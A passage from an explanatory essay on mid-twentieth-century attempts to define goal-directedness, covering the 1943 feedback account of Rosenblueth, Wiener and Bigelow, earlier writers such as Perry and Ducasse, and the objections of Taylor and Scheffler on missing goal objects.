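# Mid-twentieth-century definitions of goal-directedness and their counterexamples

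## What were these definitions meant to explain?

Behaviour, or a system, is goal-directed if it is aimed at some outcome. A cat hunting a mouse is goal-directed, while a stone rolling down a hill seems not to be, even though the stone also ends up in a definite place, and does so more reliably than the cat catches the mouse. Between 1943 and the late 1970s, scientists and philosophers tried to explain this difference in ordinary causal terms. They appealed first to feedback, then to the flexibility of the behaviour, then to the organisation of the system behind it.

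The goal state of behaviour is the outcome it aims at, and its goal object is the thing it aims at, if there is one. When a cat chases a mouse, the goal state is having caught the mouse and the goal object is the mouse. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) pointed out that the cat runs to where the mouse will shortly be, not to where it is. If the mouse doubles back, the cat turns too. It is natural to say that the cat runs in order to catch the mouse, but nobody says that a stone rolls down a hill in order to reach the bottom.

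The American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry, in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917), explained why the stone does not qualify. When a moving body slows down and stops, the same law determines every moment of its motion. The final rest may strike an onlooker as special, but the earlier moments no more happen for its sake than for the sake of the moment just before it, when the body was still moving. Perry thought that an event happens "in order to" bring about a sequel only if the fact that it leads to that sequel rather than another helps to explain why it happens.

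That demand looks impossible to meet, because the capture comes after the chase and later events do not cause earlier ones. Ducasse, in *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology* (1926), asked how a fact that has not yet occurred could cause one that has. Tugby, in *Teleology* (2024), offers a good reply to this worry as it stands, which is that a knife can be for cutting even if it never cuts anything. In that case, there is no future cutting to cause the knife's sharpness. Statements about ends are then at least partly about what a thing can do now.

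This still doesn't explain which present feature of the cat, missing from the stone, makes it true that the chase is for the sake of the mouse. For a human hunter, the obvious answer is an intention. That answer is much less obvious for an amoeba, and it can hardly be given for a tadpole growing into a frog or a thermostat holding a room at 20 degrees.

### Teleology, goals and functions

Teleology is the description or explanation of things by the ends they serve or pursue. The word comes from the Greek *telos*, "end". According to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990), the German philosopher Christian Wolff coined it in a Latin treatise of 1728 to name the part of natural philosophy that explains what things are for. The practice is much older than the word. Aristotle distinguished four kinds of cause, or answers to the question of why something is as it is: its matter, its form,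 the source of the change that produced it, and its end, called the final cause. For a house, these are the bricks, the plan, the builder and the provision of shelter.

Tugby is cautious about the story, often told to students, that Descartes and his contemporaries drove final causes out of science, because biologists and many others still explain things by their functions and regard such explanations as indispensable. He suggests that when recent philosophers say science can do without teleology, they typically mean only that one could in principle replace talk of goals and functions with talk of mechanisms. The mid-century definitions belong to that project. Rosenblueth and his co-authors held that teleology had been discredited chiefly because people had defined it to imply a cause later than its effect, and that in rejecting this idea they had needlessly dropped the concept of purpose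 as well.

A goal is different from a function. A function is what something is for, and nearly any part of an organism may have one. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, remarks that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. Antlers do not do anything, whereas goals belong to activities and processes, and to the organisms that carry them out. For example, we can say that a swallow, or its migration, has the goal of reaching a warmer climate.

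When a behaviour has both a function and a goal, the two are often the same. Attracting mates, for example, is both the goal and the function of a bird's courtship dance. But the two can differ, and Okasha takes his example from the philosopher Larry Wright, who wrote in 1973 about freshwater plankton that change their depth during the day. Wright said that the goal of this movement is to keep the light around them roughly constant, which experimenters can discover using artificial lamps, while its function is to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha says the benefit is more likely escape from predators, but accepts that the goal and the function differ. The plankton move in response to light, but what helps them survive is something that merely varies with it. So knowing why natural selection preserved a behaviour isn't enough to identify its goal. It also follows that a good definition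 of goal-directedness may not explain what antlers are for.

### Definition and counterexample

The mid-century writers wanted a set of necessary and sufficient conditions for goal-directedness. A condition is necessary if nothing is goal-directed without meeting it, and a set of conditions is sufficient if whatever meets all of them is goal-directed. The definition also had to be reductive, meaning that it could not use words such as "goal", "purpose" or "intention". If it succeeded, someone who knew only the physical facts about the cat and the stone could work out which was pursuing something.

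Such a definition covers all cases, so a single counterexample refutes it, however many other cases it gets right. One proposal is that an act is purposive whenever some later result would not have come about without it. Ducasse rejected this condition as neither necessary nor sufficient. A plant needs moisture in the soil to live, but the moisture is not there for the plant's sake. The proposal counts the moisture's presence as purposive, so it is too broad. If a boy shakes a tree to bring down an apple that the wind was about to bring down anyway, he shakes it on purpose. The proposal excludes his act because the apple would have fallen without it, so it is also too narrow.

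The defender of a definition can then either add a clause to handle the awkward case or deny that the case is what the critic takes it to be. An added clause may let in some other unwanted case or bring back the idea of a goal under another name. Denying the case is more reasonable than it sounds, because the method depends on cases about which everyone agrees. Okasha describes how the philosopher Ernest Nagel argued in 1977 against the biologist Ernst Mayr, who held that goal-directed processes are those that run on an evolved program. Nagel replied that the knee reflex is programmed but plainly not directed at a goal. This objection works only on someone who already agrees that the reflex is not goal-directed. Okasha notes that both men assumed they already knew which phenomena were goal-directed, apart from a few problem cases, and tested their theories against that knowledge. People agree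 well enough about cats and stones for such tests, but they never agreed about thermostats.

### Why the question pressed by the 1940s

Biologists had long disagreed about whether living bodies obey only the laws that govern non-living matter. In *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, the Cambridge philosopher Broad (1925) complained that it was never quite clear what either side meant. On his account, the mechanists held that nothing happens in a living body that could not happen in a non-living one, and that its behaviour follows from its structure and the ordinary laws of physics and chemistry. The vitalists denied this, and some of them supposed that a non-material agent, an "entelechy", guides the organism's growth and reactions. Broad suspected that many people were sympathetic to the idea of entelechies because organisms seem so purposive. He thought this a poor reason, because an entelechy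 able to design a body would need to know far more about matter than any physiologist does, and so would have to be a god rather than the humble mind the theory supposes.

Broad also tried to separate teleology from the question of who or what designed the system. He called a system teleological if its parts are what one would expect had an intelligent being built it for some purpose, and if closer examination continues to support this supposition. A watch meets both conditions and is entirely mechanical, so a system can be both teleological and mechanical, despite the supposed conflict between the two. The definition is not reductive, however, because it uses the word "purpose". Broad's test helps an investigator recognise a teleological system but leaves open what physically makes it teleological.

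A definition of purpose in observable terms would have been useful to psychologists, both behaviourists and those who still tried to deal with inner purposes. Edwin Holt reported in *Response and Cognition I* (1915) that many students of animals had begun to call their subject the science of behaviour and to dwell less on animal consciousness. By 1931, according to Skinner's *The Concept of the Reflex in the Description of Behavior*, it was common practice to extend the reflex from laboratory preparations to the behaviour of whole organisms. This was the programme of behaviourism, which confined psychology to what an observer can record, so behaviourists could not explain the cat's chase by what the cat had in mind. Powers (1978) placed William McDougall and Edward Tolman among the psychologists who kept trying to deal with inner purposes.

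### Writers before 1943

Arguing against Rosenblueth and Wiener in 1950, the philosopher Richard Taylor cited several earlier writers who had already covered the same ground. One was the psychologist Stevenson Smith, who published an article on regulation in behaviour in 1914. In *Experiments in Educability*, Smith speaks of "negative regulation" when a departure from stability brings about its own correction. For example, a floating ball stops the pump when the tank is full, and a boat that rolls to one side rights itself because gravity has more leverage the further it tilts. "Positive regulation" covers reactions to favourable conditions, such as a squirrel storing food or a prospector digging for gold. The scheme also covers rivers, which migrate to more stable channels. This is harmless in an account of regulation, but an account of goals on the same lines would fail to separate a cat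 from a stone.

Perry distinguished the many things that tend *to* equilibrium, as a clock does when it runs down, from the far fewer that tend to *maintain* it. A clock would maintain its equilibrium only if it had a further mechanism that rewound the spring whenever the tension was spent. A candle flame recovers its shape after a gust of wind only because the gust has stopped; the flame does nothing to oppose it. Perry did find machines that maintain an equilibrium, namely the thermostat and the governor that keeps a steam engine's speed steady.

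He summarized the pattern as E + R = C, where E is the action of the environment, R is the response, and C is a constant result. If a cold wind draws five units of heat out of a house, the furnace puts five back, and if the wind draws eight, the furnace supplies eight. The wind varies independently, the furnace's output varies with it, and the sum stays at zero. With small changes, the formula also covers growth, where the sum increases step by step until the organism matures. It covers migration too, where a bird's whole journey offsets the full onset of winter, although the first day's flight does not yet offset any of it.

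The cyberneticians would propose something very close to this a quarter of a century later, and Taylor called the view that Perry reviewed virtually identical to theirs. Perry himself did not fully endorse it. He argued that, given the rule, the furnace fires because of the cold, not because firing will keep the house warm, and that only the second explanation would make the behaviour purposive in the strict sense. He preferred to call such adjustment automatic and to keep the word "purpose" for adjustment that can itself be modified. He admitted that there was no absolute ground for refusing the word to a thermostat, and that distinguishing the principles mattered more than labelling them.

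Ducasse denied that a tank with a ball float acts purposively when it refills itself after someone draws off water. He considered the process purely mechanical, and said that people call the restored water level an "end" only because they have an interest in it themselves. On his definition, an act is purposive when the agent desires some result, believes that the act will lead to it or that it depends on the act, and acts because of that belief and desire together. The prospector meets this definition, but the squirrel doesn't, since nobody supposes it believes its nuts will save it from starving next winter. Ducasse allowed that belief and desire might themselves be arrangements of neurons. But he didn't say which arrangements, and his definition doesn't help anyone who wants a single account for people, embryos and machines.

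C. A. Mace argued in 1935 that one can plausibly treat any state that actually results from a process as its end. This raises a difficulty for every attempt to identify a process's goal by observing its outcome.

### Machines that track a target

The war gave the question a new kind of example. On 20 September 1940, with Britain under air attack, the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote to Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research, to offer his help. Galison (1994) quotes the letter in *The Ontology of the Enemy*. Wiener went on to work with the engineer Julian Bigelow on an "anti-aircraft predictor". A shell takes time to reach its height, so the gunner has to aim ahead of the aircraft. The predictor was meant to forecast from tracking data where the aircraft would be when the shell arrived. A cat chasing a mouse faces the same problem, but the aircraft had a pilot, and Najafi and Galison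 (2003), in *The Ontology of the Enemy*, note that success depended partly on what sort of enemy Wiener imagined at the controls.

The device was not a success, but Pickering argues in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour in terms of negative feedback, in which a system uses its remaining distance from a target state to correct its behaviour. Engineers had known about feedback since the steam governors of the nineteenth century. Pickering thinks the new step was to generalise it as far as possible, across machines, animals and people, and he sees in this the influence of Wiener's friend Arturo Rosenblueth, a Mexican physiologist. In *An historical essay on cybernetics*, Asaro counts at least three independent discoveries of similar ideas, one of them by Gerd Sommerhoff, who later defined goal-directedness without relying on feedback.

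By then engineers had also built torpedoes with target-seeking mechanisms. Such a torpedo had no entelechy, beliefs or desires, and every part of it obeyed the same laws as the rolling stone. Yet it steered towards its target, as the cat does. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow used it as one of their examples when they published their definition in 1943.

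## How did the 1943 feedback account define purposeful behaviour?

Rosenblueth and colleagues defined two terms that readers have often confused. They called behaviour purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed to a goal, and teleological if negative feedback also controls it. By their own admission, the first definition is vague; the second is narrower and much more informative. They reached both by dividing behaviour into smaller and smaller classes, without using mathematics.

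### Input, output and energy

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow began with a method they called "behavioristic". The investigator picks out an object from its surroundings and records only its output, meaning any change it produces in the surroundings, and its input, meaning any outside event that changes the object. This method leaves out the object's materials and internal structure. They contrasted it with a "functional" approach, which studies how the object works inside.

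This choice let them put a torpedo and a cat in the same class. They knew of no difference in kind that would require separate methods for studying the behaviour of machines and of organisms, though they knew the two are very different internally. Animals consist largely of proteins and other colloids, and machines mostly of metal. The fastest nerve fibres carry about a thousand impulses a second, while electrical machines can manage a million or more.

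Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow defined behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. A stone rolling down a hill and a ball in the air therefore both behave. They saw that so broad a term was of little use without further divisions, so they first divided behaviour by the source of its energy. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy, even if it took in that energy earlier and stored it. Otherwise the behaviour is passive. The flight of a thrown ball is passive because all the ball's energy comes from the throw.

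Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow also classed the soaring flight of a bird as passive, because the bird only controls energy that remains in the air around it. They divided only active behaviour into purposeful and purposeless, so, oddly, a bird that soars towards its nest can't be behaving purposefully until it flaps its wings. The energy condition does seem to exclude the rolling stone, because gravity drives it, but that reason has little to do with goals.

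### Purposeful behaviour

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines active behaviour as purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to the attainment of a goal. A goal is a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a "definite correlation in time or ..." with another object or event. The correlation is in space when a torpedo hits a ship, and in time when a drummer comes in on the conductor's beat. The final condition is the goal state, and in the torpedo example the ship is the goal object. All other active behaviour is purposeless, or random.

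"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" argues that only some machines are purposeful, contrary to the claim that all of them are. Designers build a roulette wheel so that its behaviour has no purpose. A clock has a purpose for its maker and runs in an orderly way, but there is no final condition towards which its movement "strives". A gun may serve a definite purpose, but someone can also fire it at random, so attaining a goal is not intrinsic to what the gun does. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism, however, is intrinsically purposeful. Engineers had coined the term "servomechanism" for such machines.

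These examples separate a maker's or user's purpose for a machine from any purpose in the machine's own behaviour. A watch passes Broad's test for a teleological system because of its design. Rosenblueth and his co-authors asked whether the watch's behaviour is directed at a goal, which is closer to what we want to know about the cat.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" is less satisfactory on clocks. It denies that a clock is purposeful because there is no specific final condition toward which it "strives", but "strives" is another word for the thing being defined. An alarm clock that rings at seven, just as the morning train leaves, does reach a definite correlation in time with another event. If it still isn't purposeful, something other than the final correlation must exclude it, and the only candidate in the definition is that nobody would interpret its behaviour as directed at a goal.

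Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow saw that critics might find the phrase "may be interpreted" in their definition too vague to be useful, and they answered by appealing to voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink from a glass chooses to bring it to the mouth, not to contract certain muscles by certain amounts in a certain order. They concluded that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact and not a matter of arbitrary interpretation. They added that stimulating the motor regions of the brain does not reproduce voluntary actions, and suggested that this is because the stimulation sets off the pathways to the muscles without setting off a purpose. In *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener made the same point about picking up a pencil. Only expert anatomists know which muscles they use to do it, and few of them could do it by deliberately contracting each muscle in turn.

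This is a good reason to believe that people have purposes, but a much weaker reason to believe that torpedoes do. An observer of inputs and outputs also cannot record our awareness of our own voluntary actions. Rosenblueth and colleagues conceded that their definition was "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but kept the concept because they found it useful. The definition is not reductive, since it uses the word "goal" and leaves whoever interprets the behaviour to explain "directed".

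### How negative feedback works

Engineers used "feedback" broadly for any arrangement that returns part of a device's output to it as input. In positive feedback, the returned signal adds to the original one. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of control devices, gives the example of a microphone too close to its loudspeaker, where the system keeps picking up and amplifying the same sound until it howls. In negative feedback, the returned signal works against the remaining error. In the 1943 paper's terms, signals from the goal hold back output that would otherwise carry the object past the goal.

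James Watt's governor regulates a steam engine's speed without anyone supervising it. Wiener describes two balls that hang from rods on either side of a rotating shaft. If the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and upwards, and the linkage closes the valves that admit steam. If the engine slows down, the balls drop and the valves open. The feedback is negative because it opposes what the engine is already doing.

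Suppose a device stands on a straight track, 8 metres to the right of its target. At each step it measures its error, *e*, and moves back by a fixed multiple, *k*, of that error. The new error is *e* − *ke*, or (1 − *k*)*e*. If *k* is one half, the error falls from 8 to 4, then to 2, then to 1. If a gust of wind pushes the device another 3 metres away when the error is 2, the error becomes 5. The same rule then reduces it to 2.5 and 1.25, even if nobody foresaw the gust or wrote a special instruction for it.

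If *k* is 2.5, the same rule moves the device towards the target each time but overshoots so far that the device ends up further away than before. The device starts 8 metres to the right of the target, moves back 20 metres, and ends up 12 metres to the left. It then moves 30 metres and ends up 18 metres to the right, and after that 27 metres to the left. In the table, a minus sign means the device is to the left of the target.

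| Multiple of the error corrected (*k*) | Successive errors, in metres | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8, 4, 2, 1 | The device closes in from one side |
| 1.5 | 8, −4, 2, −1 | It overshoots but still closes in |
| 2 | 8, −8, 8, −8 | It swings back and forth indefinitely |
| 2.5 | 8, −12, 18, −27 | It swings more and more widely |
| −0.5 (positive feedback) | 8, 12, 18, 27 | It moves steadily away |

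This device closes in on its target only if *k* is between 0 and 2. Wiener calculated the limits for several other devices. If a device reproduces its input after a fixed delay, the limit on the strength of the feedback is 1. Some devices have no limit. He also found that if a ship's rudder turns at a speed proportional to the ship's deviation from its course, no amount of this feedback will keep the ship steady. So a device can have a goal, in the sense of the 1943 definition, and constantly correct its errors, yet be unable to settle at that goal.

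Nothing in these calculations refers to the device's future arrival at the target. Each movement depends on the present error, and each new error depends on the movement just made. This is why *The Engineering of Purpose* credits the 1943 paper with replacing the impossible future cause by present causes that act in a circle. The paper itself is more cautious. It declines to discuss causality and holds that purposefulness, as it defines the term, is independent of any cause, initial or final. It does say that teleology in this sense is compatible with determinism, so a torpedo's behaviour may be teleological even if earlier events fix every turn it makes.

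### The patient and the glass of water

The 1943 paper gives an example of feedback failing. Rosenblueth and colleagues imagined a machine designed to run into a moving light, steering by the light's direction and intensity. If the machine badly overshoots when the light moves, it receives an even stronger signal to turn back. If it overshoots again, the swings grow and the machine misses the light. They blamed inadequate damping, meaning that too little in the machine limits its swings, and said the feedback then becomes positive at certain frequencies. This can happen when a correction arrives so late that the machine is already swinging back, and the correction pushes it further in that direction.

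The example grew out of Wiener's work with an experimental tracking apparatus. The apparatus oscillated violently when its sensitivity was too high, according to Sugimoto's *ウィーナーの「サイバネティクス」構想の変遷*, a Japanese study of Wiener's changing plans for cybernetics. Wiener recalls that he and Bigelow then asked Rosenblueth whether any patients overshoot in the same way when they reach for something. Rosenblueth immediately named a well-known condition, purpose tremor, which is often associated with injury to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. Rosenblueth presented the group's ideas at a meeting in New York in May 1942, the year before the paper appeared.

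A patient with a damaged cerebellum shows no obvious disturbance at rest. But when a doctor asks him to carry a glass of water from a table to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass approaches, and the water spills. Wiener compares him with a patient who has lost part of his feedback because syphilis has damaged his spinal cord. That patient's legs no longer send the brain information about their position, so he has to watch his feet as he walks, and he falls if blindfolded. The cerebellar patient still receives feedback, but Wiener supposed that the patient's muscles no longer respond to it in the correct proportion.

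The three men suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. Zimmet, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Cerebellar patients have intact feedback control*, later found that patients' feedback has the same gain as that of healthy people, so they correct errors just as strongly, but their corrections lag substantially further behind. A leading hypothesis, which *Feedback and feedforward control are differentially delayed in cerebellar ataxia* describes, is that the cerebellum uses internal models of the body and its environment to predict movement. The patients' difficulty may therefore lie more in the timing of their corrections than in their size. Late corrections can also make a machine oscillate, so the comparison with the machine may still hold even if the suggestion about the cerebellum needs amending.

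The definition of teleological behaviour doesn't depend on that guess, but it is hard to apply to the patient. His hand moves in response to its distance from his mouth, so the error controls his behaviour, and by that criterion it is teleological. But negative feedback is supposed to restrain movements that would overshoot the goal, and in his case it doesn't. If the feedback has in fact become positive, his wildest swings are not teleological. Yet Rosenblueth and his co-authors wrote that his purpose goes unfulfilled, which implies that he still has one. Critics later used unreached goals as an objection to definitions of this kind.

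### Orders of prediction

Rosenblueth and colleagues further divided feedback behaviour according to whether it involves prediction. An amoeba simply follows the source of whatever it reacts to, and there is no evidence that it anticipates where a moving source will go. A cat chasing a mouse makes what they called a first-order prediction, because it has to predict only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires second-order prediction, because the thrower also has to foresee the stone's path. Shooting with a sling or a bow requires prediction of a still higher order.

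Prediction requires information about time and at least one dimension of space, so an animal's senses can limit it. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow said that a bloodhound on a trail does not predict, because the strength of a scent indicates only distance. They supposed that the nervous system also sets a limit, and that a rat or a dog probably can't make predictions of the third or fourth order. They suggested that the ability to make predictions of quite high orders might be part of what distinguishes humans from other mammals. They offered no experiments to support these ideas about the nervous system.

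Teleological behaviour doesn't require prediction, since the amoeba qualifies without it. But prediction is somewhat hard to explain using Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's method of studying only inputs and outputs. They remarked that a machine that tracks a light predictively needs a structure that can interpret what its photoelectric cell receives. An observer can tell from inputs and outputs that one machine predicts and another with the same cell does not, but must look inside them to find out why.

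### Does purpose require feedback?

The classification also leaves it unclear how the two definitions fit together. Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that "all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back", because an object can't attain a goal without some signals from the goal at some time. Yet they also described a class of purposeful behaviour without feedback, in which no signals from the goal modify the behaviour while it is under way. They gave the example of a frog striking at a fly. The strike is probably over before nerve impulses could travel from the frog's eye to its brain and on to its muscles.

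Stressing the words "at some time" does not reconcile these statements. The frog does receive a signal from its goal, since it has to see the fly before it strikes. But a signal that only starts a movement is not negative feedback as they defined it, because it doesn't correct any error in that movement. Another of their examples, a machine that someone sets to hit a luminous object although the machine is insensitive to light, never receives a signal from the object at all. Whoever set the machine must have aimed it, but the same is true of a gun, and they had denied that a gun is purposeful for roughly that reason.

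The thrown stone raises a similar problem. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" classes throwing a stone at a moving target as predictive behaviour, which it treats as a kind of feedback behaviour. But once the stone has left the hand, nothing the target does can change the stone's path, so the thrower can use feedback only while taking aim. If taking aim is part of the throw, then watching the fly should be part of the frog's strike, and the frog's behaviour involves feedback too. Whether an act counts as feedback behaviour depends on where we say it begins and ends, and the paper gives no rule for deciding this.

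A defender could make feedback a necessary condition of purpose and deny that a frog's strike at a fly is purposeful. Some early readers understood the paper in roughly this way. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* gives the paper's conclusion as "purposeful, or teleological, behavior is controlled by negative feedback". This makes the account clearer, but a frog catching a fly is surely goal-directed if anything is. A defender could instead accept that the strike is purposeful, but then it is purposeful only because someone may interpret it that way.

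The definition of teleological behaviour also depends partly on interpretation. The error that controls the behaviour is the difference between the object's present state and "the final state interpreted as the purpose", so we have to know the goal before we can measure the error. Rosenblueth and colleagues did not identify the goal from the device itself, but one could try to do so by treating it as the state in which the device's corrections stop. This would be the target for the device on the track and the temperature set on the dial for a thermostat. The definition would then be much closer to a reductive one, though we would still have to explain, without mentioning a goal, what makes a movement a correction.

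Perhaps they never meant to be so exact. They granted that each of their divisions arbitrarily picks out one interesting feature, and that many other classifications are possible. Sugimoto thinks the scheme lacks a strict hierarchy and is better read as a list of the features that interested them. Sugimoto also thinks they used the word "teleology" largely as rhetoric to connect biology with engineering. Wiener recalled the paper as a programme for experiments. This account of their aims is plausible, and it would excuse most of the paper's unresolved points. Philosophers nevertheless took the paper as an attempt to define purpose. One of them, Taylor, objected in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* that people often pursue things that do not exist and so cannot send signals.

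## Can behaviour be directed at something that is not there?

A woman who has left her keys at work may spend ten minutes looking for them at home. Her behaviour has the goal of finding the keys, but there are no keys in the house to guide her search. Cases like this became a standard objection to the feedback account after October 1950, when *Philosophy of Science* printed three consecutive papers on the 1943 definitions. Taylor attacked the definitions, Rosenblueth and Wiener defended them without Bigelow, and Taylor replied.

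### Taylor's objections

Taylor called the 1943 paper highly original and provocative. He thought it had become more important than anyone could have foreseen, because Wiener's *Cybernetics* now had a following inside and outside the sciences. But he argued that the paper's main terms are so broad that almost anything satisfies them.

Taylor started with the definition of "behaviour", which covers any change relative to the surroundings. He pointed out that a still object therefore behaves if other things are moving around it, so a milestone would behave whenever a car drove past. This is odd, but it does the account little harm, because the milestone supplies no energy and the first division therefore excludes it.

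The "definite correlation" that an object reaches when it attains its goal is a bigger problem. Taylor noticed that the paper uses the word "correlation" only once and never defines it, so he took it in its ordinary sense, in which any two mutually related things are correlated. Suppose a car runs out of petrol outside a church. Its behaviour was active, because it supplied its own energy, and it has ended up in a definite spatial relation to another object. Nobody thinks it was trying to reach the church. As with the alarm clock, only the phrase "may be interpreted" excludes the car's behaviour from counting as purposeful.

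Taylor also mentioned a stricter sense of "correlation", a constant relationship between kinds of things, though he doubted that the 1943 paper used the word that way. This sense would exclude the car, since cars don't regularly stop outside churches, but it would also exclude cats if most of their hunts fail.

Taylor's other main objection was that we can't pick out the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly appealing to human purposes. A torpedo may hit a ship, explode and leave its wreckage on the seabed. The wreckage on the seabed is the final outcome, yet we say that the goal was to hit the ship. An obvious explanation is that the navy wanted to hit it. In his rejoinder, Taylor suggested that without appealing to human purposes, Rosenblueth and Wiener would be obliged by their description of a goal to count whatever state results as the goal, as Mace had thought one plausibly could.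 In that case, a torpedo that runs into a rock has reached its goal, and no torpedo can ever miss.

Negative feedback is a better guide to the goal object than the final condition is. If the ship turns, the torpedo turns too, but if someone moves a rock on the seabed, the torpedo's course does not change. We can therefore identify the ship as the goal object by finding out what the torpedo's steering responds to, without knowing what the navy intended, but this method works only if there is a ship.

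### The car and the gun

In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) responded to Taylor's objections to the earlier paper. They asked readers to imagine a car following a man along a road to run him down, guided either by a human driver or by mechanical sense organs and controls. They thought this would make no important difference to our analysis of the car's behaviour. In both cases, the car turns left if the man runs to the left. They held that if purpose is to be a scientific concept, we must be able to recognise it from the act itself, whatever the acting object is made of.

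Rosenblueth and Wiener used another example of a weapon to answer the charge that a machine's goals are really the goals of people. They imagined a radar-controlled gun that is designed to seek enemy planes but instead seeks the commanding officer's car as he drives past, and destroys it. They concluded that the gun's purpose then differs from its designer's.

This is a good reply to part of Taylor's objection. Nobody wanted the gun to follow the car, so we are not simply attributing the designer's wishes to it. But the gun's goal is still unclear. It might be to hit that car, any moving vehicle, or whatever returns a strong enough radar echo. The gun's movements that afternoon fit all three descriptions.

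The car example is less convincing than it looks, because the man is always there for the car to follow. Suppose he has left the road before the car arrives. A driver who wrongly believes the man is hiding nearby may slow down and look behind the hedges. An automatic car whose sensors detect nobody might stop, drive on or go round in circles, depending on its design. If it were designed to search, the two cars might again move in the same way, but signals from the man would not be guiding either of them. If the driver is still pursuing the man, his pursuit can't consist in responding to such signals.

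In his rejoinder, Taylor acknowledged that Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply had removed some of the difficulties, and that they were right to rebuke him for not offering a view of his own. He then offered one. Like Ducasse, he held that behaviour is purposive when the agent acts from a desire for some result and a belief about how to get it. Taylor allowed these beliefs to be tacit. If a chair collapses under a man, we can say that he believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair.

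This view easily accounts for the driver, because a false belief that the man is behind the hedge can guide a search as well as a true one. But it defines purpose in terms of belief and desire, which most later writers wanted to avoid. Simon (1976) says in *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness* that most people who had worked on teleology had tried to show that non-teleological words could replace words such as "goal" and "purpose". These writers needed another way to deal with missing objects.

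### The missing goal object

The American philosopher Israel Scheffler took up the problem in *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959) and called it the difficulty of the missing goal-object. One can set out the argument as follows:

1. If behaviour is purposeful, signals from its goal object direct it at some time.
2. A thing that does not exist sends no signals.
3. Some purposeful behaviour has a goal object that does not exist.

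These claims can't all be true. If the third is true, some behaviour is purposeful even though no signals from a goal object direct it, which contradicts the first.

The first claim restates Rosenblueth and colleagues' requirement for purposeful behaviour. They spoke of signals from the goal, but the final condition can't send them, because it doesn't exist until the behaviour succeeds. The signals must therefore come from the goal object, such as the ship or the mouse.

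The second claim needs a small qualification, because something that no longer exists may have sent signals while it did, as when a dog looks for an owner who has died. The woman's keys do exist, and she saw them this morning. The 1943 paper required only signals "at some time", so a defender could say that these cases meet the requirement. The clearest counterexamples are therefore things that have never existed. Alchemists spent centuries looking for the philosopher's stone, which was supposed to turn ordinary metals into gold. It never sent anyone a signal, but the alchemists were clearly looking for something.

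Taylor made his objection about the things that people pursue. Scheffler's example of a cat crouching in front of an empty mousehole extends it to animals. The cat only has to be wrong about what is in the hole for the problem to arise, so a defender cannot say that it arises only for creatures with language, who can tell each other stories about magic stones.

The argument shows that signals from a goal object are not necessary for goal-directedness. It doesn't show that they are insufficient, so it is no objection to calling a torpedo goal-directed when it follows a real ship. It also doesn't quite refute the broader, non-reductive definition of 1943, since anyone can interpret an alchemist's work as directed at finding the philosopher's stone, whether or not the stone exists.

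One could instead restrict the feedback account to cases in which the object exists. *Summary of the Points of Agreement Reached in the Previous Nine Conferences*, which covers the cyberneticians' meetings, comes close to doing this. It describes appetitive behaviour, such as an animal's pursuit of food, in the same terms as a self-steering torpedo "when a target or a goal could be indicated". Such devices needed a target because they steered either by their own signals reflected from it or by signals it emitted.

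The restriction is consistent, but it has a strange result when two cats crouch in front of two mouseholes, in the same way and for the same reasons. One hole has a mouse too deep inside to see, hear or smell, and the other is empty. If the mouse later comes out, the first cat will receive a signal from it, so only that cat's behaviour would qualify as goal-directed. But surely both cats are already hunting before the mouse appears.

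### Signals from the surroundings

A defender might require only that the signals come from somewhere in the surroundings, not from the goal object itself. The cat may smell a mouse that left an hour ago. The woman sees that one drawer is empty and opens the next. The alchemist reads old books and watches the contents of his crucible change colour. Earlier signals can count as well. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* uses the example of finding misplaced car keys, and argues that past experience guides us, not some future event.

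This gives a realistic picture of how people search and removes the contradiction, but it means we can no longer identify the goal object by tracing the guiding signals back to their source. That method works for a torpedo following a ship, because the signals that steer it come from the ship. When the woman searches her drawers, the signals come from the drawers, which aren't what she is looking for.

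Decoys raise the same difficulty for machines. During the Second World War, Allied ships towed noisemakers to draw away German torpedoes that steered by sound. If the goal object is the source of the signals, a torpedo that follows the noisemaker is pursuing the noisemaker and has made no mistake. If the torpedo is instead pursuing the ship, something other than the source of the signals must make the ship its goal.

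The revised condition is also too easy to meet. The wind affects a falling leaf, and the slope of a hill affects a rolling stone. If every such influence is a signal, signals from the surroundings direct the leaf and the stone too. One could require a signal to carry information relevant to the goal, but then the definition would use the word "goal".

The obvious way to exclude the leaf is to go back to negative feedback and require that the signals correct an error, but only some searches work like this. In the children's game of hunt the thimble, the other players call out "warmer" or "colder" as the seeker moves, so she can tell whether she is getting closer and turn back if she isn't. But the woman looking for her keys learns from an empty drawer only that the keys are not in it, not how far away they are.

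Perhaps we could measure her error by the number of drawers she has not yet searched, which falls, as we want, whether or not the keys are in the house, but getting that number to zero is not her goal, even though her behaviour steadily brings her closer to it. If there are ten drawers and the keys are in the third, she stops with seven left. If the keys are not in any of them, she searches all ten, and the error is zero but she still has no keys.

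The same problem arises when the keys are present. If they are in the third drawer, no signal from them helps her choose the first or the second. The 1943 requirement is loose enough to allow for this, because she eventually sees the keys, but most of the search takes place without feedback from them.

### A state instead of a thing

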